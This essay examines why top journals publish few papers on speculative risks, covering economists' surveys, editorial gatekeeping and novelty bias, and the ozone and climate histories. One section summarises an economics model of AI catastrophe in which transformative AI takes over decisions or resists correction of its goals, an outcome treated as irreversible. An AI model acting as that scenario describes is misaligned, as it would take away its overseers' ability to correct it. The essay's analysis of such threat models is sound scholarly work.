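It is less clear that their worry counts as expert belief. A labour economist who is very concerned about climate change is probably relying on climate scientists, as any well-informed citizen might. The survey asked how concerned people were, not whether they thought economists had shown the damage to be large. It shows that researchers often don't write about what worries them, but most of the people surveyed were not specialists in climate change. Specialists may well write more about it. Pestel and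 Oswald expect a similar survey of environmental economists to find a larger share working on climate change.

### How much of this is the journals' doing?

Only 12% of the economists who had not worked on climate change blamed poor publication prospects. This counts against the idea that journals alone are responsible for the missing papers. It also fits badly with Oswald and Stern's equilibrium, in which fear of rejection deters economists from working on the topic. Of the economists who had worked on climate change, more than 60% gave publication potential as one of their reasons. Pestel and Oswald themselves call the equilibrium "an unproven conjecture".

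The institute's own discussion papers show a similar shortage. Pestel and Oswald searched the abstracts and found that only about 80 of some 15,000 papers had addressed the economics of climate change, though the number was rising fast by 2021. Economists circulate these papers before publication, so the shortage existed before any journal editor had filtered them.

Journals may still have had an indirect influence. People who say they have no time are putting other projects first, and the chance of a good publication helps decide which ones. An economist might also leave the box unticked because it seems easy enough to publish on climate change in a specialist journal, even though such a paper would do little for a career. The survey did not distinguish between publishing at all and publishing in a top journal.

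The kind of evidence a field values can have the same effect. Pestel and Oswald mention that labour economists now prize studies that isolate cause and effect in past data, and that some might see climate change as a future event for which no such data exist. They reject this excuse because heat already affects workers and schoolchildren. The excuse would be much stronger for a speculative risk.

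### Management and finance

Other fields that might have been expected to study climate change published just as little about it. In *Why Have the Leading Journals in Management (and Other Social Sciences) Failed*, Goodall (2008) searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of articles published between 1970 and 2006 in thirty leading journals in each of four disciplines.

| Discipline | Articles mentioning climate change or global warming | All articles |
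|---|---|---|
| Management and business | 9 | 31,000 |
| Political science | 11 | 30,000 |
| Sociology | 40 | 25,000 |
| Economics | 63 | 51,000 |

The economics journals had published 286 articles on pollution over the same period, so they were open to work on environmental harm in general. Social scientists were also studying the climate. Goodall found about 2,200 articles on it across social science journals, but 70% of them were in journals classed as environmental science or environmental studies. She considered several explanations, including political bias and slow publication, and settled on what she called "ghettoization", meaning that climate research developed in specialist journals on the margins of the disciplines and was slow to reach the mainstream.

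Political bias seemed an unlikely explanation, because Goodall found little attention to climate change on the left too. Critical management studies, a left-leaning school that attacks established business practices, held a two-day conference in 2007 with more than 500 delegates and no session on climate change. The Academy of Management's main conference that year had about 25 sessions on climate change out of 1,664, up from one in 2003. Management papers usually go to conferences before journals, so here too the top journals had few climate papers to accept or reject.

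Management journals were slow to take up climate change. Goodall and Hill (2019), in *Business as usual won't help business schools solve the climate crisis*, repeated the search for 2007 to 2019 and found that fewer than 0.5% of 25,277 articles mentioned the subject. Wohlgezogen, Osegowitsch and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Disciplinary Norms in Management Research to Catalyze Climate Action*, found proportionally more work on it outside the elite journals. The pattern extends beyond climate change. *Not Even Trying to Change the World*, an essay based on about 5,500 articles in elite management journals, reports that only 2.8% critically addressed any great global problem, including inequality and racism. The essay attributes this to the way business schools and journal norms reinforce each other, not to indifference among management scholars.

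In finance, Diaz-Rainey and colleagues found 12 climate articles among the 20,725 that 21 leading journals published between January 1998 and June 2015. The three most prestigious journals published none. Half of the 12 were about carbon markets, which produce the long series of past prices that finance researchers like to work with. Diaz-Rainey and colleagues think the field's methods are poorly suited to future problems. They also suggest that busy academics prefer safe additions to established topics, and that many expect editors to be unreceptive.

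In 2017 the *Review of Financial Studies*, one of the three journals with no climate articles, invited proposals for research on climate finance. The competition, which Hong and Scheinkman (2020) describe in *Climate Finance*, led to a special issue with nine articles. NBIM's *Top three finance journal publication dedicated to climate finance* says that the organisers chose them from 106 submissions. NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, supported the competition with a grant, and interest in the subject was already growing, so the journal's invitation alone does not explain the response. But many finance researchers were evidently able and willing to work on climate change once a top journal had offered to publish the results.

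It is harder to establish what finance researchers believed while risk papers were absent from the top journals. Stroebel and Wurgler (2021), in *What do you think about climate finance?*, wrote to 3,570 professors in the hundred leading finance departments and received 453 replies. Of those who replied, 70% were highly concerned about climate change, and about half thought that markets were underestimating the risk. The second answer is better evidence of expert belief than general worry because it is a professional judgement about asset prices. But the survey took place in July 2021, six years after the period that Diaz-Rainey and colleagues examined, and opinions may have changed. Stroebel and Wurgler also acknowledge obvious self-selection, since 61% of the professors who replied had some professional interest in climate finance.

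### When silence means agreement

Researchers may also leave a claim out of their papers because everyone in the field already accepts it. A geologist writing about an earthquake does not argue that continents move. The best-known dispute over this kind of silence is about whether climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet.

For *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes read 928 abstracts of papers on climate change and found none that rejected the view that humans were responsible. Some took no position because they dealt with research methods or the ancient climate. John Cook and colleagues reviewed nearly 12,000 abstracts for *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013). They reported that 97% of the abstracts that took a position endorsed human causation, a figure that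 politicians and journalists have repeated ever since. The figure excludes the many abstracts that took no position.

Oreskes and Cook both read abstracts that took no position as a sign that the matter was settled. Scientists write about questions that are still open, and an abstract has little room for anything else. Cook and colleagues also asked authors to classify their own papers. The authors put far fewer of them in the "no position" group than people who had read only the abstracts did, so some abstracts took no position because they were short.

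Critics replied that an abstract that takes no position should not be counted as support for either side. David Legates and colleagues objected that very few of the abstracts said outright that humans had caused most of the recent warming, a stronger claim than that humans contribute to it. The economist Richard Tol argued that many of the supposed endorsements came from papers on climate policy or the effects of climate change, whose authors had assumed human causation without testing it. Tol objected to how Cook and colleagues had measured the agreement, but he did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported human causation.

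The critics are right that silence alone cannot show agreement. An abstract on ancient ice ages would probably not mention the cause of modern warming, whatever its authors thought about it. The case for reading silence as agreement rests on the near-absence of dissent among the papers that took a position and on the authors' own accounts of their work.

If a field had come to accept a danger, researchers might well stop publishing papers arguing that it was real, but they would still study how fast it was growing or how to reduce it. Agreement therefore cannot explain a complete lack of papers on a subject. An observer who finds no papers arguing that a risk is real should look for papers that take it for granted before concluding that nobody believes in it. The top economics journals of 2019 had few papers of either kind on climate change, so Pestel and Oswald were right to look for the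 reason in how economists choose their topics.

### Publishing without believing

Researchers can also publish conclusions they do not believe. In *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by Their Authors*, Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright (2021) argue that this can be acceptable. Many philosophers hold that people in ordinary conversation should not assert something unless it is true, or they have good grounds for it, or they at least believe it. Dang and Bright think the main results of scientific papers should not be held to any of these standards. They use the physicist William H. Bragg's early twentieth-century work to show that successful science has violated them.

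Their main reason is that science is a collective effort. A researcher whose experiment supports a surprising conclusion may still doubt it, because everything else known about the subject points the other way. If she kept it to herself until she was convinced, her colleagues could not test it or build on it. The field does better when researchers propose ideas that differ from the prevailing view, including some they think will probably fail. They still have to be honest about what they did and found.

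Researchers may therefore publish a paper on a risk that doesn't worry them. An economist who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe can legitimately publish a model in which it does, to find out which assumptions lead to that outcome, and a referee with the same doubts can recommend it.

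## Why do journals turn away papers on speculative risks?

A researcher who writes a risk paper still has to get it past editors and referees. Growiec has described how hard this was for *The Economics of p(doom)*, even though it contains a formal model of how AI could lead to catastrophe, which is much of what Cowen asked for.

Growiec and Prettner divide the path to catastrophe into steps. Let p1 be the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. Let p2 be the probability that this AI then takes over society's main decisions, and p3 the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If its goals are right at first, p4 is the probability that it resists correction when they later need it. Then

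p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If all four probabilities are 0.5, the formula gives 19%. The main result does not depend on this figure and concerns an imaginary planner who wants the best for humanity. The planner would pay a great deal to remove even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer never to develop the technology if nobody could remove it.

### Seven desk rejections

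According to Growiec, audiences at conferences and seminars received the paper well, but journals desk-rejected it seven times. He names only one of these journals, *Futures*, which publishes interdisciplinary work on foresight. It told him that the results were of potential interest but that the topic "falls outside of the scope of this journal". Another journal sent the paper to two referees and then rejected it. *Economic Modelling* finally published it.

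Both referees complained about a lack of evidence, and one called the probabilities "highly subjective". Growiec replied that nobody can measure how often humanity has lost control of a superhuman AI and died out, and that his central argument needs no particular probability. He is right that no author could supply such cases, but the argument does need other assumptions. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their result can reverse if the benefit of extra consumption has no upper limit, because the gains from explosive growth may then outweigh the loss from extinction. Also, even if a planner would pay for safety, more safety research might not reduce the danger, and a referee could fairly ask for evidence that it would.

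One referee found the definitions of alignment and corrigibility (an AI's openness to having its goals corrected) too abstract, and wanted practical ways to implement them. Asking for precise definitions is reasonable, but nobody yet knows how to align such a system, so an economics paper can hardly be expected to explain how.

The referees also objected to the assumption that people could never reverse an AI takeover. This was a fair objection, since a takeover that people could undo would be much less dangerous, but Growiec answered it with a joke about film heroes. In the revised preprint of April 2026, Growiec and Prettner keep the assumption and defend it by arguing that AI capabilities will grow much faster than human ones. They also call their values for the four probabilities "rough numerical guesses" and decline to predict p(doom). Their 2025 abstract called current safety efforts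 "vastly insufficient", and the revised abstract drops "vastly". They thank two reviewers and an editor for their suggestions but don't say which changes these prompted.

Growiec's account shows that at least one worried economist wrote a paper and submitted it to journals, but not why the editors rejected it. He quotes the reason given by only one of the seven editors, and he chose which of the referees' remarks to repeat. Seven rejections in a row are also less unusual than they sound. If journals desk-reject 70% of submissions whatever the topic, and decide independently, an ordinary paper has an 8% chance of being desk-rejected seven times in a row. If they desk-reject 90%, the chance is almost one half.

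Few researchers publish rejection records that would allow a comparison. *The Rocky Road to Rejection Resilience* reports that 47 of one researcher's manuscripts were rejected at least once between 2019 and 2023, but only seven of them three or more times. By that standard, Growiec and Prettner had a very bad run of rejections. But people who have had a bad run are more likely to write about it, and some researchers aim for more selective journals than others.

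Other papers on the subject were easier to publish. Growiec's *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024) had already appeared in *Technological and Economic Development of Economy*. A commenter on his post had published about ten peer-reviewed papers on transformative AI, after many rejections, and thought that work on surviving a nuclear winter was even harder to publish. If that is typical, editors are wary of speculative catastrophes in general rather than AI in particular. Growiec also points out that the Stanford economist Chad Jones had warned of existential risk from AI in a top journal, though he attributes that publication to Jones' reputation.

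### What editors decide alone

At some journals, editors desk-reject a large majority of submissions. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* (2026) describes a single editor deciding quickly, often from the title, the abstract and a brief look at the rest. The editor judges novelty, fit, priority and likely interest, none of which has an objective definition. When several editors of the same journal independently screened the same manuscripts, they agreed only modestly, and their disagreements came from these criteria.

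A letter that says a topic is out of scope is weak evidence of the editor's real reason, because an editor who finds a paper weak or far-fetched can send the same letter as one who thinks it belongs elsewhere. Scope rules can also exclude papers for reasons other than their topic. A 2015 editorial in the health research journal *Implementation Science* explains that the journal rejects many studies without review because their contribution seems minor or is not clearly explained. The journal also usually excludes meeting reports, whatever their subject. A journal that accepts only original data would likewise exclude most papers on speculative risks, without its editors ever discussing the risk.

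In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014) distinguishes two judgements that authors tend to confuse. Specialists have to assess whether researchers did the work properly and whether their conclusions follow. Editors decide which papers are most important or most likely to interest their readers. Bloom, an editor at the *BMJ*, wrote that complaints about peer review often concern the editors' judgement. Desk rejections usually reflect that judgement too, so even a series of them is little evidence of whether any specialist found a mistake.

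Editors choose fairly well on average. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review went on to receive fewer citations than those they rejected after review. But the three journals also rejected the 14 manuscripts that later became the most cited, 12 of them without review. Siler and colleagues suspect that journal gatekeeping works poorly for unconventional or outstanding work.

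Citations partly reflect the prestige of the journal in which a paper appears, so a rejected paper starts at a disadvantage. To account for this, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (2018) compares rejected papers with others in the journal that eventually published them. On average, the rejected papers received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper there, so outsiders should not assume that a rejected risk paper was important work that the first journal failed to recognise. Still, neither study looked at papers on future dangers, whose importance may not be clear for decades.

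### Data before scenarios

Growiec first attributes his difficulties to journals' preference for empirical studies. He accepts this preference for most subjects but thinks it doesn't suit AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. He writes that economists may only begin to understand the effects of GPT-3 when people are already using GPT-5.

George Akerlof, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2001, argues more broadly in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020) that economics rewards "hard" research and therefore neglects important problems that economists can approach only in a "soft" way. Central Banking's *Akerlof warns economics is biased against methods seen as 'soft'* places physics at the hard end of the scale and history at the soft end. Within economics, quantitative methods are seen as harder than qualitative ones, and studies that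 isolate cause and effect are seen as particularly hard.

Akerlof had compared this to a "multi-tasking problem" in slides for a 2017 talk, *Sins of Omission*. If an employer rewards only the tasks that are easy to measure, employees neglect the others. If economists count only simple models and statistics as science, they will likewise choose problems that suit those methods and neglect others, however important. As a result, nobody studies some questions, even though no editor has set out to suppress them.

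This explains the absence of essays on AI risk better than it explains Growiec and Prettner's troubles. Their paper was mathematical, and simple modelling is one of the two methods in Akerlof's narrow definition of science, but they had no data to check their model against. A verbal argument such as Carlsmith's would have lacked equations as well. Some editors therefore demand more than the model Cowen asks for, so an author who supplies one may still go unpublished.

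Editors' preference for data also influences which views of the future get published. Growiec contrasts his scenarios with a well-known forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. An economist can base that forecast on today's tasks and costs, but someone who expects a break with the past has much less data to use. A search of economics journals could therefore find many papers on AI and almost none on catastrophe, and those proportions wouldn't show how many economists hold each view.

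### Unusual ideas and mixed disciplines

Growiec has since added that reviewers dislike unfamiliar setups, that editors are cautious, and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish. Large-scale tests of this kind of complaint have had mixed results.

*Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) examined 1,056,936 research articles from 2001, across all disciplines. It counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, with allowance for how difficult the combination was to make. The novel papers typically appeared in journals with a lower impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) than expected. But data on published articles alone can't show whether the top journals rejected the novel papers or never received them.

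Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, also examined submissions, using publishers' files on 20,538 manuscripts at the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 at 47 journals in the physical sciences. They too measured novelty by unusual combinations of cited journals, and they found no general bias against it. The journals accepted 32% of manuscripts overall, and accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Editors also favoured novelty when deciding which manuscripts to send to referees. At *Cell*, the most selective of the journals, they sent out the most novel fifth 14.5 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth.

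Conventional papers did even better. Teplitskiy and colleagues scored each paper's novelty by its most unusual combinations and its conventionality by its typical ones, so one paper can score highly on both. Journals accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 percentage points more often than the least conventional fifth, although *Cell* was an exception. Editors in these fields therefore seem to like papers that combine a new idea with familiar material. Papers on AI catastrophe often lack that familiar material, because they have a new subject, a new kind of model and sources from several disciplines.

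Drawing on several disciplines can itself be a disadvantage. In the same study, papers that cited a wider range of journals were less likely to be accepted, but the effect came from *Cell Reports* and was not significant at *Cell* or in the physical sciences. The penalty is therefore not universal, and none of these journals covers economics or the social sciences.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found a penalty for novelty in an experiment on grant proposals. A medical school invited short proposals for research on hormonal diseases and received 150. The experimenters gave each of 142 accomplished researchers 15 randomly chosen proposals, without names, to score from 1 to 10. Proposals counted as novel if they paired medical keywords that no earlier paper had paired. A little novelty raised the scores, but the most novel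 fifth scored clearly worse. The estimated difference between the least and most novel proposals was 2.7 points. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that the most novel proposals were less promising.

Less expectedly, the experiment found that researchers rated proposals closest to their own expertise about one point more harshly than those furthest from it, probably because specialists notice more faults. An interdisciplinary paper might therefore benefit from referees who know only part of its subject, or suffer because each referee attacks the part they know. For example, a machine-learning researcher might criticize the assumptions about technology in a paper on AI catastrophe, while an economist criticizes its model of growth.

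### Judging work before anyone has done it

Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, offer an explanation based on timing for why novelty would hurt a grant proposal but help a journal article. Here "high-risk" means that the research may fail, not that it concerns a danger. They assume that scientists value a result by how much it changes people's beliefs. A proposal's reviewer has to guess the result, whereas a journal's referee can see it.

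They illustrate this with a decisive test for life on Mars, in a hypothetical field where 70% of researchers are sure there is none and 30% are equally sure there is. A researcher in the minority expects to find life and change the minds of the other 70%, so she values the publication at 0.7. A researcher in the majority expects to find nothing and surprise only 30%, so he values it at 0.3. If either has to apply for a grant first, reviewers who care only about what they will learn themselves value the proposal at zero, because each is already sure of the answer. If the reviewers also care about what their colleagues will learn, their average valuation is (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.42.

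A researcher with an unpopular belief can therefore do well by finishing the work and surprising everyone, but only if she can get it funded. Teplitskiy and colleagues mention this theory as a possible reason journals accept novel papers, since the authors already have results that can persuade sceptical referees.

Gross and Bergstrom do not discuss speculative risks, but their argument suggests why papers on them might be an exception. Growiec and Prettner submitted finished work, but nobody can run the test that would settle whether AI will cause extinction. With no surprising observation to weigh against her doubts, a referee has to judge the scenario by what she already believes about the future, much as she would judge a proposal.

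In the model, researchers also avoid questions their colleagues regard as settled, because those colleagues would dismiss a contrary result as a fluke. If most of a field thought a risk absurd, the worried minority would therefore write little about it. That silence would be evidence of what the majority thinks, but not of how large the minority is.

A second model, in Gross and Bergstrom's *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), starts from the fact that the scientific community sees what researchers publish but not how hard they work or how ambitious their failed projects were. A researcher who publishes nothing may have tried something bold or may have been lazy. If the community rewards publications to encourage hard work, it penalizes both, so researchers choose safe projects. Very large rewards for major discoveries could encourage bolder work, but would make careers so insecure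 that researchers would be worse off. Since scientists largely set their own rewards, the model implies that they will not choose this system.

The model is deliberately simple, with identical scientists who each attempt a single project. But the problem it describes is familiar to a young economist deciding whether to spend three years on a paper about AI catastrophe. If no journal accepts the paper, a hiring committee will see no publications from those years.

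Some evidence suggests that scientists would take more risks than the system they work in encourages. In 2021, Gross and Bergstrom cited a survey of researchers who had received fast emergency grants for work on COVID-19. Of these researchers, 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they had steady, unrestricted funding, and 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others think unlikely. *Choose Your Moments* attributes part of the problem to the way funding agencies score proposals. They usually average reviewers' scores, which puts novel ideas at a disadvantage because such ideas seldom please every reviewer. When biomedical researchers chose between hypothetical projects, they tended to prefer those that divided the reviewers.

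Growiec's experience was the opposite of what the theory about grants predicts. Poland's National Science Centre funded the research through a grant to study whether artificial general intelligence would "bring extinction or cornucopia", in the words of its title. This public funder committed the money before seeing any results, while journal editors rejected the finished paper.

### When the danger is already accepted

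Patrick Brown, a climate scientist, claims that top journals have the opposite bias once a field has accepted a risk. He argues in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Social Feedback Loops That Constrain Climate Science* that researchers improve their chances at *Nature* and *Science* by asking how climate change makes something worse, and reduce them by comparing climate change with other causes. He says he took this approach himself in a *Nature* paper on wildfires, which deliberately considered only the influence of warming.

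Brown examined the fifty highest-ranked climate articles on Google Scholar that the two journals had published in the previous five years. He judged that almost three quarters encouraged faster cuts in emissions, openly or by implication, and that none focused on the dangers of restricting energy too much. He also reports that *Nature* desk-rejected his cost-benefit analysis of the Paris climate targets, which found net harm to the world economy up to 2100. *PLOS ONE* later published a version.

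Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, denied that the journal had a preferred narrative. She pointed out that referees had noted that the wildfire paper left out other causes, and that Brown had argued against including them. The journal had published the referees' reports with the article, so readers could check this. Steven Davis, one of Brown's co-authors, said that nobody knew whether editors would have rejected a different version.

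The replies seriously weaken the wildfire example, because the referees asked for what Brown believed they would punish. His count doesn't settle the question either, because he classified the articles himself and Google Scholar ranks them largely by citations, which depend on other researchers as well as editors. Most climate papers might also warn of harm because most effects of climate change are harmful. To detect a bias, someone would have to compare accepted and rejected manuscripts of similar quality, as Teplitskiy and colleagues did for novelty. The desk rejection may not reflect bias, since Brown himself says that *Nature* rejects about 92% of submissions.

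If he is even partly right, though, a paper count can mislead in both directions. Editors may publish too few papers on a danger that seems fanciful and too many alarming papers on a danger that everyone accepts. A lack of papers playing down an accepted danger would then be weak evidence that no expert wants to play it down.

### A place for arguments

Machine-learning conferences have recently made more room for papers without new results. The International Conference on Machine Learning opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Authors use these tracks to argue for a view about the field or its future, as many risk papers do, and referees assess the argument.

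The change makes paper counts from before and after 2024 hard to compare. If more risk papers appear at these conferences, researchers may have become more worried, or people who were already worried may have found somewhere to submit. To tell which, an observer would have to check whether risk papers had also increased in the main tracks, where the rules for position papers do not apply. But if a danger is missing even from the position papers, its absence is stronger evidence than before, because the leading conferences now have a place for arguments without experiments.

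## Were top journals late on ozone, climate change and pandemics?

Some of the papers on speculative risks that editors reject may be early warnings of real dangers. People who think top journals are slow to cover new hazards often cite the ozone layer, climate change, AIDS and COVID-19. Testing this claim requires three dates for each hazard: when someone first gave a credible warning, when a top journal first published one, and when most specialists accepted it. Journals may be responsible for a delay between the first two dates, but any delay after that has another cause, because the warning is already in print.

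| Claim | First credible warning | First paper in a top journal | Broad expert acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC gases can destroy ozone | 1974 | 1974 | Late 1970s |
| Ozone over Antarctica collapses each spring | 1984 | May 1985 | Late 1985 |
| Burning fossil fuels warms the planet | 1938 | 1938 | 1979 |
| A new immune disease is spreading | June 1981 | Autumn 1981 | End of 1981 |
| SARS-like viruses in bats could infect people | 2007 | 2013 | 2015 |
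| COVID-19 spreads through the air | Early 2020 | May 2020 | 2021 |

Historians could dispute several of these dates, especially those of the first warnings, because warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. But by far the longest gap in the table, the 41 years for climate change, came after publication.

### A danger nobody had observed

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and solvents. In 1973 the chemist James Lovelock and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that one of these gases was present throughout the air over the Atlantic. They wrote that it posed "no conceivable hazard".

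Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland then asked where the gases ended up. In June 1974, also in *Nature*, they argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy a great many molecules of ozone, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light.

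Molina and Rowland's paper described a risk that was still speculative, since nobody had observed any loss of ozone, but one of the world's most selective journals published it within months. It probably helped that every step in their argument was a chemical reaction that other laboratories could measure. Growiec and Prettner could not offer their referees any comparable way to measure the steps that lead to an AI catastrophe.

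An outsider who searched *Nature* in early 1974 would have found no papers warning about CFCs and one explicit reassurance. Those results were a fair guide to what experts thought, since hardly anyone had considered the question, but they gave no indication of the danger.

In 1976 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory. According to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), specialists then expected the damage to be slow. They thought it would appear first about 40 km up, where there is little ozone to lose, and that total ozone overhead would fall by only about 1% per decade. Natural variation and drifting instruments might hide such a change for ten years or more.

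The ozone loss over Antarctica was much worse than anyone in the field had expected. The journals had carried no warning of a sudden collapse because no expert foresaw one. An observer could have correctly inferred expert belief from the journals, but would have badly underestimated the danger by relying on that belief to judge its size.

### Who saw the ozone hole first?

Shigeru Chubachi measured ozone at Japan's Syowa station in Antarctica from February 1982 to January 1983. *Antarctic springtime decrease of ozone* (Ogawa and Shibasaki, 1987) explains that he used moonlight to take readings through the polar night, which gave him a full year of data. He was the first to show clearly that ozone there reaches its lowest point in spring, and his October reading was the lowest in the station's history. He presented the results at a conference and published them as *Preliminary result of ozone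 observations at Syowa* (1984) in a special issue of the memoirs of Japan's National Institute of Polar Research, but few people noticed them.

The paper that drew wide attention appeared in *Nature* in May 1985. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had October ozone readings from Halley Bay going back to 1957. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, and 300 units would form a layer 3 mm thick if brought down to the ground. Ogawa and Shibasaki report that the October average at Halley Bay stayed near 300 units until the late 1970s and had fallen below 200 by 1984, a loss of more than 30%.

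Chubachi published first, in a minor journal, but that does not show that the elite ignored the discovery. He reported one unusual year, whereas Farman and his colleagues had a trend over 27 years and a proposed cause. A single low reading was not alarming in itself. Bhartia and McPeters point out that satellites had occasionally recorded about 200 units over Antarctica since 1970, and nobody knew whether those values were real or measurement errors. They do not suggest that any top journal had rejected Chubachi's work.

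NASA's software flagged the low readings from the ozone hole as doubtful but kept them. It estimated ozone by comparing each measurement with 21 standard profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 units, and it could not reliably process values far outside that range. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on those data, dismiss as misinformation the popular story that NASA missed the hole because its computers threw the low readings away.

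NASA's slowness had more ordinary causes. In October 1983, Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings. The centre did not handle the satellite data, and there is no record that anyone there passed his question to the team responsible for it. That team could not have answered anyway, because slow computers had left it about nine months behind.

When the team processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984, it noticed the surge in flagged readings within hours. According to RealClimate (2017), a blog run by climate scientists, researchers usually suspect the sensor in such cases, so they next compare its readings with measurements from the ground. The only Antarctic data publicly available at the time came from the South Pole, where the ground instrument showed normal ozone, about twice the satellite's value. The ground readings were wrong, probably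 because of an operator's mistake, and the scientists responsible later retracted them. Halley Bay's readings would have resolved the discrepancy, but the British had not sent them to the international data centre.

New data from the South Pole confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984. In December the team submitted an abstract to a conference in Prague, where it showed the first map of the hole the following August. So for about five months before the *Nature* paper, a group of specialists believed that ozone had collapsed over Antarctica, and no journal reader could have known. Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team's record, but the date of the abstract supports their account. The Prague paper never appeared in print, although other scientists reproduced many of its slides.

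Most of the delay was therefore in collecting and checking data. Governments took longer, signing the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, in 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning. Bhartia and McPeters think the ozone hole may not have directly influenced the signing, since plans to phase out the gases had begun earlier, but that it greatly helped the public and policymakers accept the treaty's demands.

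### Forty years from Callendar to consensus

The idea that carbon dioxide could warm the planet is much older than the worry about it. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount in the air would raise temperatures by 5 to 6°C, but he thought this would take 3,000 years of burning fuel. In 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar argued in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Meteorological Society*, a leading journal in the field, that the warming had already begun. He expected it to do good, so his article was not exactly a risk paper.

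Meteorologists could read about the idea in journals, but the evidence for it was thin. Nobody had reliable measurements of carbon dioxide until Charles David Keeling began taking them in 1957, on a Hawaiian volcano and in Antarctica. By 1965 his measurements clearly showed a rise. That year a panel advising President Lyndon Johnson warned that emissions could cause "measurable and perhaps marked" changes in climate by 2000. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published a model in which doubling carbon dioxide warmed the planet by 2°C.

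In 1963, however, J. Murray Mitchell showed that the world had been cooling since the 1940s. Some scientists blamed dust and other fine industrial particles, which reflect sunlight. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated in *Science* that a fourfold increase in such particles might trigger an ice age. The journal had again been quick to publish a warning, but this one was mistaken. Critics soon found that Rasool and Schneider had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide.

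Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, tested the now common belief that climate scientists of the 1970s expected an ice age. They searched the archives of *Nature*, the American Meteorological Society and the journal library JSTOR for papers from 1965 to 1979. They kept those relevant to the climate of the coming decades or century, and sorted them by whether they pointed towards cooling, warming or neither. They listed every paper, so readers can divide the results into two periods.

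| Direction | Papers, 1965–1974 | Papers, 1975–1979 | Citations of all papers up to 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 5 | 2 | 325 |
| Neutral | 10 | 10 | 424 |
| Warming | 13 | 31 | 2,043 |

Warming papers outnumbered cooling papers by more than two to one even in the first period, and by more than fifteen to one in the second. They also received 73% of all the citations, so other scientists were paying attention to them.

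Many of the 44 warming papers are not risk papers, because Peterson and colleagues classed a paper as warming if it estimated the effect of doubled carbon dioxide, even if it made no forecast. They also followed up references by hand and included a few official reports that may not have been peer reviewed. None of this is likely to reverse the ratio of 44 to 7.

Unusually, there is also some direct evidence of expert opinion. In 1977, after a severe winter in the eastern United States, a survey of 24 eminent climatologists found that they tended to expect slight warming. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with the papers. An outsider who had counted papers in the late 1970s would have judged expert opinion correctly.

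Someone who relied on the press in the 1970s could easily have misjudged what climate scientists believed. *Newsweek* ran a story on "the cooling world" in 1975, and the *New York Times* published one article that year on possible cooling and another on warming. Peterson and colleagues think cold weather prompted such stories. In Science News' *Cooling climate ‘consensus’ of 1970s never was*, Peterson says the results were "a surprise to us" because sceptics had repeated their version so often that he and his colleagues had misremembered the period.

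By 1978 James Hansen and his colleagues had largely settled the question of particles. They put data from the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali into a climate model, which correctly reproduced the size and timing of the cooling that followed. They concluded that greenhouse warming had become a stronger influence than particles. In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The foreword to its report warned that waiting to see "may mean waiting until it is too late".

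In climate science, the long delay before 1979 came from missing measurements and conflicting evidence, and the delay since then has been mostly political. Leading economics journals took decades to pay much attention to climate change, but *Science* and *Nature* had already covered the danger.

### Do scientists play down the worst outcomes?

A field can accept a danger and still say little about its most extreme forms. Hansen complained of this in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). He thought that glaciologists' papers understated their worry about ice sheets collapsing, because scientists gain more respect from caution than from alarm. He recalled that when John Mercer warned in 1978 that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, those who called him alarmist seemed more authoritative.

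*Nature* published Mercer's warning, and by Peterson and colleagues' count the paper had 48 citations by 1983, more than most of the other warming papers. His case therefore does not show that journals suppressed the warning. If there was reticence, it was in what other researchers were willing to endorse.

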